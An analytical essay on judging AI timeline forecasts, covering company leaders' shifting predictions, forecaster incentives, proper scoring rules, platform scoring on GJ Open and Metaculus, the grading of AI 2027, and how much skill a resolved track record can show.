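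Later accounts were more favourable. Daring Fireball's writer returned to the prediction after a year expecting to laugh at it, but *Claim Chowder* (2026) concluded that Amodei had been not exactly right but not far wrong. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's Boris Cherny said in January 2026 that AI was writing "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. He made the claim in a post on X and didn't explain what he had counted. Redwood Research recommends giving little weight to such informal remarks and more to precise figures in a company's official documents, which more people check for errors.

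Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI is still unresolved, and a vague margin of error could keep it that way for years. Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI had progressed about as he expected, give or take "a year or two". With that margin, a forecast of early 2027 would count as correct even if powerful AI arrived in early 2029. Redwood Research proposes a stricter rule, under which the forecast is wrong if AI clearly can't do almost all AI research without human help by the start of July 2027.

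A reader can also look for signs before then. In November 2025, Redwood Research described what would have to happen first for powerful AI to arrive in March 2027. AI would need to complete most engineering tasks that take a person many months by September 2026, and do virtually all research engineering by December. OpenAI's figure of 35% on tasks of four to eight hours falls far short of that pace. The figure comes from a different company and covers more than engineering, so it doesn't establish what Anthropic's systems can do, but it makes the early 2027 date look unlikely. Redwood Research had given that date a probability of about 6%.

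### Deadlines that keep moving

Musk's predicted dates have stayed roughly the same distance in the future. In April 2024, he expected AI smarter than any one human around the end of 2025. At some point he gave the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest, according to Báo Mới's *Elon Musk dự đoán trí tuệ nhân tạo*. In August 2026, he predicted superhuman AI for all digital work by the end of 2027. A few weeks later he extended this prediction to all fields, with 2028 as the latest date, as Jin (2026) reports in *ИИ превзойдёт людей во всех областях к концу 2027 года*.

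Musk's longer forecast also moved later. In April 2024 he thought AI would probably exceed all humans combined in five years. In July 2026 he told *The Economist* that this was about five years away, according to Népszava's *Elon Musk* (2026), so the predicted date had moved by about as much time as had passed, 27 months. He has also moved a forecast earlier. AzerNEWS's *Elon Musk predicts humanoid robots will surpass human capabilities* notes that before 2024 he had forecast artificial general intelligence by 2029.

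A forecast that misses its deadline was wrong, even if the forecaster later sets a new date. But several missed deadlines for the same milestone provide overlapping evidence. If AI had not surpassed every individual human by the end of 2025, it had not done so by the end of 2024 or 2023 either. Someone who predicted the milestone for each of those years would have three misses, but together these would show only that the milestone had not arrived by the end of 2025. The number of misses is better evidence about the forecaster, who didn't change their method after either of the first two.

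Misses on different milestones overlap less, but they can still have one cause. Suppose a company leader predicts dates for five milestones and each arrives about a year late. Suppose also that lasting bias varies between leaders with a standard deviation of 12 months, and that each date has an unrelated error with a standard deviation of 6 months. The errors of one leader's dates then correlate at 144/(144 + 36), or 0.8. As evidence on whether company leaders in general predict too early, the five misses are worth about 1.2 independent ones, because they mostly reflect this leader's method or incentives.

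Repeated misses also don't show that the milestone is far away. A leader who says "next year" regardless of the evidence provides no information about whether it is near or far, so readers need other sources to estimate the date.

### Correcting for a stable bias

The five misses do give a good estimate of that leader's bias. Their average has a standard error of 2.7 months (6/√5), so a reader could add 12 months to the leader's next date and expect a typical error of about 6.6 months. A forecaster with a consistent bias can therefore be more useful than an unbiased one whose errors vary widely.

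In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) thinks readers would have done well over the previous 18 months if they had assumed that whatever company leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months.

This rule doesn't specify whether to add time or multiply it, and we can't tell which is right from one miss, but the choice matters greatly for longer forecasts. Amodei's forecast of three to six months for AI-written code has a midpoint of 4.5 months. Redwood Research guessed that the prediction would take 9 to 15 months to come true at Anthropic, with a midpoint of 12. That is 7.5 months longer than Amodei's midpoint, or 2.7 times as long. Anthropic forecast powerful AI around the start of 2027, about 22 months ahead. Adding 7.5 months gives August 2027, while multiplying the 22 months by 2.7 gives early 2030.

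Correcting a speaker's dates also requires that those dates depend on the evidence. If someone always says "the end of next year", adding a year gives a date that still moves back a year every year. A reader can check whether the milestones the speaker dated earlier arrived before the ones dated later. If they didn't, no fixed adjustment will help.

A bias calculated only from milestones that have arrived will usually be too small, because it leaves out the worst misses, whose milestones are still overdue. Forecasters may also claim that a milestone has arrived when others disagree. On November 22, 2026, after an Anthropic researcher announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with Claude, Musk wrote that "undeniable superintelligence has arrived". El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* notes that he named no model that had reached this level and gave no specific evidence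 in the post. The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that cars still can't drive themselves in all conditions. Musk's forecast for the end of 2025 was only 11 months late if he is right, but if LeCun is right, the error is still growing and its final size is unknown.

### Why forecasters might exaggerate or refuse to revise

A forecaster's past bias is a good guide to their next prediction only while its causes stay the same. Forecasters may care about rewards as well as accuracy. *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen, 2006) compares those who compete for a prize with those who want to seem well informed.

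Competition makes forecasts differ more. Suppose ten people with identical evidence compete to predict the year a milestone will arrive, and those who are right share a prize. The evidence gives 2030 a 50% chance, 2031 a 30% chance and 2032 a 20% chance. If everyone honestly names the most likely year, each has a 50% chance of winning a tenth of the prize, or 5% of it on average. If one person switches to 2032, that person has a 20% chance of winning all of it. The incentive to switch disappears only when five people name 2030, three name 2031 and two name 2032, so half of them publish a year they don't consider the most likely. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's winner-take-all contest, forecasts likewise differ more than the forecasters' beliefs do.

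The desire to seem well informed can also push forecasts towards the general view. Suppose everyone expects a milestone in 2035, and a forecaster's private evidence points to 2029. If both deserve equal weight, the honest forecast is 2032. An audience that assumes honesty would infer from this forecast that the private evidence pointed to 2029. But the forecaster expects the truth to be nearer 2032, and would look better informed if the audience thought the evidence pointed there. Publishing a forecast of mid-2033 creates that impression. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that if the audience understands this incentive, forecasts stop leaning towards the general view but become less precise.

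Company leaders usually give dates much earlier than the general view, so the contest model describes them better. Investors can also reward them for a prediction years before its outcome is known, which gives them a motive that neither model includes. If investors know that a leader's dates run a year early, they will add a year to any date the leader gives. They would then take an honest date to mean a year later, so the leader has to exaggerate to be understood. This exaggeration can last even though it fools nobody, and a reader can correct for it. The correction fails when the motive changes, for instance if the leader exaggerates more before selling shares.

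Reluctance to revise has a similar explanation. Tilman Ehrbeck and Robert Waldmann point out in *Why Are Professional Forecasters Biased?* (1996) that an audience sees a forecaster's revisions before it sees the outcome. Able forecasters need only small revisions because their first forecasts are good, as was true of the most accurate people in the Good Judgment Project. Less able forecasters can therefore look better by revising less than they should. By this reasoning, a company leader would keep a predicted date as bad news arrived and change it only when it had become indefensible. Redwood Research feared that Anthropic would do this with its prediction for early 2027, admitting a mistake late, if at all, instead of changing the date during 2026.

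However, Ehrbeck and Waldmann's own test went against their strategic models. Professional forecasts of interest rates showed the biases typical of inaccurate forecasters, which suggested mistakes in judgement more than deliberate imitation of accurate forecasters. AI company leaders may likewise believe the early dates they predict. People who expect AI to transform the world soon are more likely to found AI companies, and sincere optimism can bias their predictions as consistently as a financial motive can.

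It is hard to infer a motive from the dates of Hassabis's forecasts alone. In December 2025 he thought artificial general intelligence could be five to ten years away. By May 2026 he suggested about 2030 or possibly sooner, and he later gave 2028 or 2029. Each revision made his company's work sound more urgent, but many forecasters outside the companies also moved their dates earlier in 2026, so he may simply have responded to the same news.

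### What companies knew

Mowshowitz thinks forecasters were slow to believe the companies. He points out on thezvi that employees with access to secret results had been openly warning that progress was accelerating, and he thinks other people should have asked what those employees had seen. He concedes that someone who looked only at released models could reasonably have concluded that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump. Results from unreleased models, which METR's estimate included, ruled out that conclusion.

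A speaker with an incentive to exaggerate can still provide information, though less than a neutral one, and its statements are stronger evidence the less they serve its interests. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that AI is greatly speeding up a company's research, and that the company would announce a great speed-up 95% of the time if it were real and 60% of the time if it were not. After an announcement, the reader's probability should rise only to 40%. If the company instead reported that it had found no great speed-up, the probability should fall to 5%.

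By that reasoning, OpenAI's reports of its agents' limitations deserve more weight than its announcement that it had met its goal. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses such data to argue that influential forecasts, including *AI 2027*, greatly overestimate how well AI handles real research. He finds that the length of task AI could complete inside OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly from June to October than those forecasts implied. This finding doesn't contradict METR's estimate, which covered only well-specified tasks at another company. Naam also notes that Anthropic has not released data as detailed as OpenAI's.

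Even a company's admission that its systems fall short needs some caution, because a company that fears regulation may want them to seem less advanced. Giving outsiders access to the systems helps whether the company wants to overstate or understate its progress. Access is most useful when the company has to agree on how to define and measure a milestone before anyone knows the result.

Inside information also covers only some of what company leaders predict. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania accepts that people in the industry were right that AI would improve very quickly, but asks where the economic growth and job losses are. A company can learn what its next system will do from its unreleased models, but it learns much less from them about how quickly hospitals, banks and governments will change the way they work. Company leaders have little advantage over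 outside economists in predicting those changes.

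## How should a sequence of revised forecasts be scored?

Readers can judge how far to trust a forecaster by comparing past forecasts with what happened. Statisticians have good ways to score a single forecast, but someone who revised a forecast ten times before the outcome has at least ten scores. The rule for combining those scores can determine which of two forecasters looks better.

### Scoring one forecast

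The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 60% scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. Some organisations add the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles every score and gives a scale from 0 to 2. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and higher scores are better. A forecast of 60% scores −0.51 if the event happens.

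Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that forecasters do best, in expectation, by reporting the probability they actually believe. Suppose a forecaster believes q and publishes p. The expected Brier score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is smallest when p = q. The expected logarithmic score is q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p). It is highest when p = q, the only point where its slope, q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), is zero.

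Some sensible-looking scores fail this test. One example, from Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, is a score equal to the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. On whether a fair die will land on six, an honest forecast of 17% scores 0.72 on average, while a dishonest 5% scores 0.80. This score is equivalent to absolute error, which *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) uses as its example of an improper rule.

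The two proper rules differ most on extreme forecasts. Moving from 99% to 99.9% improves the logarithmic score by only 0.009 if the event happens but worsens it by 2.3 if it doesn't. Metaculus prefers the logarithmic score because it wants careful forecasts of unlikely events with large consequences.

### Three ways to score a sequence

Suppose a question is open for 100 days and the event then happens. Forecaster A says 20% for 90 days, then posts nine forecasts of 95% over the last ten days. Forecaster B says 60% throughout. The table gives their average Brier scores under three rules.

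| What counts | A | B | Better forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last forecast only | 0.0025 | 0.16 | A |
| Every update equally | 0.066 | 0.16 | A |
| Every day equally | 0.58 | 0.16 | B |

The logarithmic score produces the same reversal. Without the minus signs, A's results are 0.05, 0.21 and 1.45, and B's is 0.51 each time.

Scoring only the last forecast mostly measures who followed the news to the end, and it gives forecasters no reason to be accurate earlier. Scoring every update equally lets forecasters choose how much each opinion counts by how often they post it. A posted 95% in all nine late updates. If A had posted it only once, A's average score over two forecasts would have been 0.32, twice as bad as B's. A beats B under this rule only because of the repetition.

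Daily scoring weights each forecast by how long people could have relied on it. Anyone who consulted A on a random day would probably have been told 20%. But 20% may have been the right probability until day 90, so this doesn't prove that A was a poor forecaster. If the event had not happened, A's average daily score would have been 0.13 and B's 0.36.

The choice also affects real track records. Readers discussing *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* got a Brier score of 0.126 for the site's community forecasts by averaging over each question's whole life. The score for roughly the same questions was 0.092 under the site's default setting, which used only the forecast standing at resolution.

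A researcher who values early warning can give early days more weight. *Kairosis* (2024) compares forecasts at an early, a middle and a late point, with weights that fall steadily over time. If the weights in the example fell steadily to zero on day 100, A's last ten days would carry 1% of the total weight. The rule remains proper if the researcher fixes the weights beforehand.

### Who got there first

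An average score ignores the order of the forecasts. Beuoy (2026), in *Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation*, imagines two people forecasting a basketball game at the start of each quarter. Bob gives the home team an 80%, 50%, 50% and 80% chance of winning, and Alice gives it 50%, 50%, 80% and 80%. The home team wins, and both forecasters have a mean squared error of 0.145. But both times they disagree, Bob moves to Alice's number the next quarter.

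Beuoy proposes making forecasters bet against each other. Each starts with $50, sizes bets using the Kelly criterion (a standard formula for maximising long-run growth), and adjusts them after every update. Bob loses $9.45 to Alice whoever wins the game, because their forecasts agree at the end, which settles all the bets. The same method leaves A with $47.50 and B with $52.50. The result is close because the method depends on changes in the forecasts, not on how many days each one stood.

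This method gives running scores before anyone knows the outcome, which makes it attractive for distant AI milestones. Its weakness is that it uses agreement among forecasters in place of the outcome. If several forecasters move to 2027 after reading one report, anyone who had already forecast 2027 gains points, even if the report is wrong.

### How forecasting platforms do it

Good Judgment Open (GJ Open) is a public website that grew out of the Good Judgment Project. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, it calculates a Brier score for each day and carries a forecast forward until the forecaster changes it. Metaculus does much the same with the logarithmic score but measures time continuously, so a forecast that stands for an hour counts one twenty-fourth as much as one that stands for a day.

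| | GJ Open | Metaculus |
|---|---|---|
| Basic score | Brier, from 0 to 2 | Logarithmic |
| Comparison with others | Median score that day | Average score of everyone else at that moment |
| Days before the first forecast | No score, and the relative score shrinks with the share of days missed | Score of zero |
| Days after an early resolution | Left out | Score of zero until the scheduled closing date |

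Comparing forecasters at the same moment matters because questions usually get easier with time. Suppose C joins A and B's question on day 91 and forecasts 95%. On GJ Open, C's Brier score is an excellent 0.005, compared with 0.32 for B. But A is also at 95% by then, so the median score for those days is 0.005 too, and C's relative score is zero. On Metaculus, C gets about +2 for beating B during a tenth of the time the question was open. If A and B had been the only forecasters, they would have scored −94 and +94.

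Both sites therefore encourage people to forecast early and keep their forecasts up to date. Multiplying a score by the share of days covered, which Metaculus calls coverage, stops latecomers from getting full credit for forecasting only on the easier, later days. Other organisers instead assign scores for the missed days. In the tournament that *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) describes, anyone who started late received the median score for each day they had missed.

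### Questions that close early

Averaging over days can stop being proper if the event itself ends the question. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, consider an event with a 10% chance of happening in two weeks' time. If it doesn't happen then, it won't happen at all, but the question stays open for a year. A forecaster publishes p for the first two weeks and 0% after that. If the event happens, p determines the entire score, and if it doesn't, p counts for only 2 weeks out of 52. The expected Brier score is

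0.1(1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52)p²

The expected score is lowest at p = 74%, so someone who believes 10% does best by publishing 74%. Sempere and Lawsen show that GJ Open's rule has this flaw. Metaculus avoids it by averaging in zeros from the time a question resolves until its scheduled closing date. The first two weeks then count for 2/52 of the score whether or not the event happens, and the best forecast is again 10%.

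Forecasts of AI milestones are especially exposed to this problem because a question such as "Will this milestone arrive before 2030?" can resolve "yes" at any time but "no" only at the deadline. Under a rule like GJ Open's, forecasters can gain by exaggerating the chance of an early arrival and lowering it later. A reader might mistake the decline for an honest response to the milestone not arriving. Sempere and Lawsen doubt that people do this deliberately, but they found a GJ Open question, on whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office, where forecasts started suspiciously high.

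### Skipping and copying

Forecasters can also improve their scores by choosing which questions to answer. Someone with an average Brier score of 0.09, on the scale from 0 to 1, has an incentive to skip every question with a probability q between 10% and 90%. Even if they know q exactly, their expected score on such a question, q(1 − q), is worse than their average. The AI milestones that readers most want forecasts of often have probabilities in that range. Adding up relative scores, as both sites do in their competitions, removes this incentive because a skipped question counts as zero.

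Adding up relative scores rewards copying. The error of an average forecast is never larger than the average error of the individual forecasts, so a person who copies the community forecast on every question will usually beat the typical forecaster without doing any work. Lawsen, then among the top 50 forecasters on Metaculus, thought that copying could take a newcomer into the top 100 within a few months under the points system at the time. Copying also makes the community forecast slower to change and agreement among forecasters less informative.

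Metaculus now hides the community forecast at the start of many tournament questions. It also calculates a "spot" score, which normally uses only the forecast a person has in place when the community forecast becomes visible. This score is a better measure of a person's own judgement than one earned while they could see everyone else's answers.

### Scoring a distribution of dates

The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, applies the Brier score to the forecast probability of arrival by every possible date and adds up the results:

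CRPS = ∫ (F(s) − 1{s ≥ t})² ds

F(s) is the forecast probability that the milestone arrives by date s, and t is the date it actually arrives. The term 1{s ≥ t} is 0 for dates before arrival and 1 from then on.

Suppose a milestone arrives at the start of 2030. One forecaster had spread probability evenly over the ten years from the start of 2027, and another was certain it would arrive at the start of 2032, so both had a median of 2032. The first scores 1.2 years and the second scores 2 years, the full size of the miss. Lower scores are better, so the first forecaster gets credit for having considered 2030 possible.

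Metaculus instead uses the logarithm of the probability density (roughly, the probability per unit of time) at the date the milestone arrives. That score gives no extra credit for probability placed close to that date, whereas CRPS does. Either rule scores one distribution at a time, so scoring a sequence of revised distributions still requires averaging the scores over days, with weights fixed in advance.

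When a forecaster publishes only one date, it should be scored by absolute error if it is a median and by squared error if it is a mean. In *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026) simulated 10,000 products that eventually fail and several forecasters of the failure dates. One forecaster used all the available information correctly, and another had the same information but predicted failures too early. When the forecasters' mean dates were scored by absolute error instead of squared error, the second forecaster scored better than the first.

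The most likely date is even harder to score, because no scoring function makes the peak of a continuous distribution the best answer. Readers can mark the year right or wrong, but then a one-year miss counts the same as a twenty-year miss. This limits what we can learn from whether *AI 2027* got its year right, since 2027 was Kokotajlo's most likely year, not his median.

### Before the milestone arrives

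Most of the larger AI milestones have not been reached yet. Scoring forecasts only on the milestones that have been reached favours people who predict early dates. Taggart and colleagues scored forecasts for their simulated products this way after four months, when about 21% had failed. The forecaster who predicted failures too early scored 0.24 and the ideal forecaster 0.32 (lower is better), although the ideal forecaster was clearly better once all the products had failed.

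A fair score includes every milestone and compares forecasts only up to a cut-off date. For a full distribution, the assessor adds up the squared errors for dates before the cut-off and ignores the rest. For a median, the assessor replaces any date after the cut-off, whether forecast or actual, with the cut-off. If the cut-off is the start of 2029 and a milestone has not arrived by then, a median of 2027 is already two years wrong, while medians of 2033 and 2070 both have an error of zero so far. Taggart and colleagues prove that no comparable method exists for mean dates, which is another reason for AI forecasters to publish medians or distributions.

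The cut-off must not depend on progress toward the milestone. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (2026) extends the method to cut-offs that differ from case to case, but only if, given what the forecasters knew, the cut-off is unrelated to the arrival date. An organiser who abandons questions when the milestone starts to look distant would break that condition and protect overly optimistic forecasters from poor scores.

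Scores up to an early cut-off may be a poor measure of the forecasts people care about. In August 2026, Kokotajlo and Halstead each gave Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by January 2027. If it doesn't arrive by then, both will have a Brier score of 0.01 for that date, even though their medians were more than a year apart. Scores for January 2030 will separate them better, because Halstead gave 60% and Kokotajlo just under 90%. If Automated Coder has arrived by then, Kokotajlo will score about 0.01 and Halstead 0.16. If it hasn't, Kokotajlo will score about 0.8 and Halstead 0.36.

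An assessor who can't wait that long can score forecasts that resolve sooner, such as those of benchmark results, but must then judge how they relate to the milestone. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later. But someone can expect rapid progress on benchmarks and still give a late date because they think benchmarks reveal little about real work, and good benchmark forecasts would not show that this person's date is right.

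### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* offers the most detailed example of this indirect approach, because the scenario included many predictions for 2025. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared 15 quantitative predictions with what had happened. It gave each a pace, where 100% means that reality moved as fast as the scenario and 50% means half as fast. The pace is not a proper score. The scenario gave single values without probabilities, so the pace can't show whether the forecasters were suitably uncertain.

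The accuracy of *AI 2027*'s predictions varied widely. It predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The scenario had a company reaching a $500 billion valuation in June, and OpenAI reached it by October.

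Lifland and Kokotajlo summarised the pace as roughly 65%. Averaging within categories and then combining the categories gave 58% to 66%, depending on the method. Treating all 15 predictions equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The AI Futures Project explains that seven of the 15 concerned computing power, which had grown mostly on schedule.

As a simplified example, suppose all seven computing predictions were at 100% and the other eight averaged 53%. The mean of all 15 is 75%. If the predictions are instead grouped into five equally weighted categories, and the four other than computing average 53% each, computing's weight drops from nearly half to a fifth and the overall figure falls to 62%.

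This difference can shift the takeoff date implied by the same 15 results by almost a year. In the scenario, AI development takes off at the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 58% of the predicted pace, those 21 months become 36, and the takeoff starts around April 2028. At 84%, it starts around May 2027.

Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred categories because they consider computing power less central to their uncertainty than what AI can do with it. Grouping also helps if the seven computing predictions tend to be wrong together, because counting them separately would give one trend too much influence. Metaculus similarly reduces the weight of highly correlated questions in a tournament. But grouping also gives a category with a single, badly measured prediction as much weight as a category with seven predictions.

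Later figures for the pace were higher. A note added in July 2026 put it at about 75%, and the August update put it at 70–90%, depending on the metrics and the averaging method. But the August list of predictions was different, and no longer included the slow SWE-bench result. Regrading the same predictions at both dates would have shown how much of the increase came from faster progress and how much from the changed list. According to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo moved his own date for Automated Coder only one month earlier because of the grade.

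### When authors grade themselves

The authors know best what they meant, but they also have a stake in the result, and several of the grades required judgement. The prediction for METR's time horizon is the clearest case, because the graph published with *AI 2027* contained an error. Lifland and Kokotajlo reported that the time horizon grew at 66% of the pace shown on that graph, and at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the underlying model that matched the scenario's speed. A reader would reasonably take the published curve as the prediction, while the authors can reasonably say that the model shows what they believed.

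Self-grading can work against the authors. They later decided that they had overestimated how much AI was speeding up software research in early 2025. Their estimate of the speedup at the end of 2025 was about the same as their original estimate for the start of the year, so the grading showed progress far behind the scenario's schedule. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project said this arguably made the grade unfairly harsh, because AI's contribution had grown significantly during the year.

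Authors can also be tempted to doubt a measure after it contradicts their forecast. Their largest error in August concerned how much the public cares about AI, and they wondered whether they should have chosen a different survey. A different survey may have been better, but they would have had less reason to question this one if it had matched their prediction.

Outside graders have less of a stake, but they still have to interpret vague statements. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) graded 35 predictions from Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, and marked 19 as totally correct. The share marked totally correct fell from seven of nine for 2022 to seven of 16 for 2024. Such a count gives obvious predictions as much credit as surprising ones. Lifland and Kokotajlo admit that one of the correct passages in *AI 2027* was already true when they published the scenario.

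Authors could avoid most of these disputes by publishing each prediction with a probability, a data source and a weight, and by naming someone else to grade them. The probabilities would allow a proper scoring rule, under which an obvious prediction at 99% would give its author almost no advantage over a rival who had also said 99%.

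## How much skill can a track record on AI questions show?

Questions about AI often have related answers. If overall AI progress is faster than most people expect, scores in mathematics, programming and computer use will all tend to exceed the usual forecast. Such questions form a question cluster, a group whose outcomes tend to go the same way for a shared reason. Someone who was right about the pace of progress can beat other forecasters on nearly all of them without special knowledge of mathematics or programming.

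Suppose two people forecast whether AI will reach a given score on each of ten benchmarks by the end of the year. One, the bull, gives every benchmark an 80% chance, and the other, the bear, gives every one 40%. In a fast year AI reaches nine of the ten scores, and in a slow year it reaches three. Fast and slow years are equally common.

| Year | Scores reached | Bull's Brier score | Bear's Brier score |
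|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 9 of 10 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Slow | 3 of 10 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| Average | 6 of 10 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

The two forecasters are equally good in the long run, but after one fast year the bull has won nine questions out of ten and leads by 0.24. An analyst who treated the questions as independent would calculate a standard error of 0.08. The lead would then be three standard errors, and the analyst would conclude that the bull is the better forecaster, even though one slow year would reverse the result.

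### The resolved record

In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions about threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the results for the first 38 questions with known outcomes. Four of the results concern AI, and the table shows the probability each group gave to the progress that occurred.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
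|---|---|---|
| MATH benchmark | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU benchmark | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY benchmark (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If these had been four yes-or-no questions, the superforecasters' average Brier score would have been 0.82 and the experts' 0.58. Someone who answered 50% every time would have scored 0.25. The experts' lead probably reflects one shared underestimate of how fast language models would improve, so it shows less skill than its size suggests.

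Over all the resolved questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Experts had also expected more progress than superforecasters in climate technology, and they were less accurate there. Their median forecast for the carbon dioxide that machines would capture from the air in 2024 was 0.60 million tonnes, compared with the superforecasters' 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. A ranking of the two groups can therefore depend heavily on which technologies the organisers ask about. The climate experts and the AI experts were different people, so this doesn't show that any individual forecaster habitually expects more progress.

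The institute, which chose the questions, found that individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. It attributes this partly to the many questions about quantities that change slowly and about unlikely events, which didn't happen.

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys experts, superforecasters and the public. Late in 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI system would score 14% on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

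The size of this miss is imprecise because, as a reader pointed out, the set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five solved. Even if all the problems were equally hard, the score would have a standard error of about 12 percentage points. The four best earlier systems had each solved one problem, but together they had solved three, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the number of problems solved by at least one system.

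The panel's forecasts of METR's time horizon also looked too low within weeks. For the longest horizon at 80% success by the end of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes, which exceeded the public's median and nearly matched the other two with more than seven months left.

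### Benjamin Todd's comparison

In October 2026, Todd compared the forecasting records of superforecasters, experts, company leaders and himself over the previous 18 months. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most and experts somewhat less, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. For example, superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July.

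Todd had joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, so he could also grade himself.

| Question | Todd's forecast | Result by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 32% by end of 2026 | 94% in September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | 6 hours by end of 2026 | Passed 3 hours in spring 2026 |
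| Share of work tasks done with AI help | 12% by 2027 | 5.7% at end of 2025 |
| Revenue of leading AI companies | $225 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion in July 2026, for OpenAI and Anthropic |

He counts the first two as misses and the other three as within his stated ranges. The verdicts on those three are provisional, because their deadlines had not passed when he wrote. He thinks his revenue forecast may turn out too high.

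Todd says his forecasts were low largely because he couldn't tell early in 2025 whether the faster progress of 2024 would last. He often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. He also hadn't fully appreciated that, on many benchmarks, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%. Either mistake would lower a forecaster's figures for several benchmarks at once, so the two misses are closer to one piece of evidence than two.

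Todd's finding that almost everyone underestimated progress also depends on whose forecasts he compared. The 421 people who answered AI Digest's survey about 2025 had unusually high expectations of AI, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI reports their median forecasts and how often their 80% ranges contained the right answer.

| Question, for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges that contained the result |
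|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

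These forecasters were roughly right about most benchmarks, much too low on revenue and too high on public concern. Someone who expected more of everything would have done better on revenue and worse on public concern, so the survey tested more than one belief. The last column can mislead, because it summarises more than 100 people's ranges for each question but only seven outcomes. If revenue had grown at the expected rate, that one change would have made most of the ranges that missed correct.

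### Scoring the 2016 survey

The longest record comes from a 2016 survey in which machine-learning researchers gave dates by which 32 tasks had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of becoming feasible. In February 2023, an assessor judged that AI had achieved ten of the tasks, and the researchers' medians had implied about nine. The researchers' Brier score was 0.21. It would have been 0.26 if every forecast interval had been 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if every one had been shorter by the same factor. The researchers therefore seem to have judged the overall pace well.

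It is harder to tell whether they also knew which tasks would come first. Someone who gave every task a 28% chance (nine out of 32) would have scored 0.22, almost the same as the researchers. The assessor reassigned the forecast dates among the tasks at random and got 0.31, but this was a single unlucky draw, so it overstates the evidence that the order mattered. With the assessor's probabilities, the average score over every possible reassignment is 0.27, and about 11% of reassignments do at least as well as the real forecasts. The assessor's method rounded most probabilities down to 10% or 50%, which may have hidden some of the researchers' knowledge.

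A few disputed judgements could change the result. When the assessor changed the verdicts on two tasks, playing StarCraft and explaining a game, the researchers' score worsened from 0.19 to 0.21. The score would have worsened to 0.24 if the assessor had accepted that a chatbot released around the cut-off could write a good school essay.

The errors also clustered by type of task. AI had progressed faster than forecast at writing and programming, and slower at robotics and playing games. The close match between nine expected successes and ten actual ones therefore came partly from errors that happened to cancel out. A survey with more questions about language and fewer about games would have made the same researchers look too cautious.

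### Enough questions to separate two forecasters

Suppose that one forecaster's Brier score is better than another's by 0.05 per question on average, and that the difference varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.2. Over n independent questions, the average difference has a standard error of 0.2/√n. The advantage equals two standard errors when

n = (2 × 0.2 / 0.05)² = 64

Even with 64 questions, the observed lead would by chance fall below two standard errors about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting the advantage requires about 130 questions.

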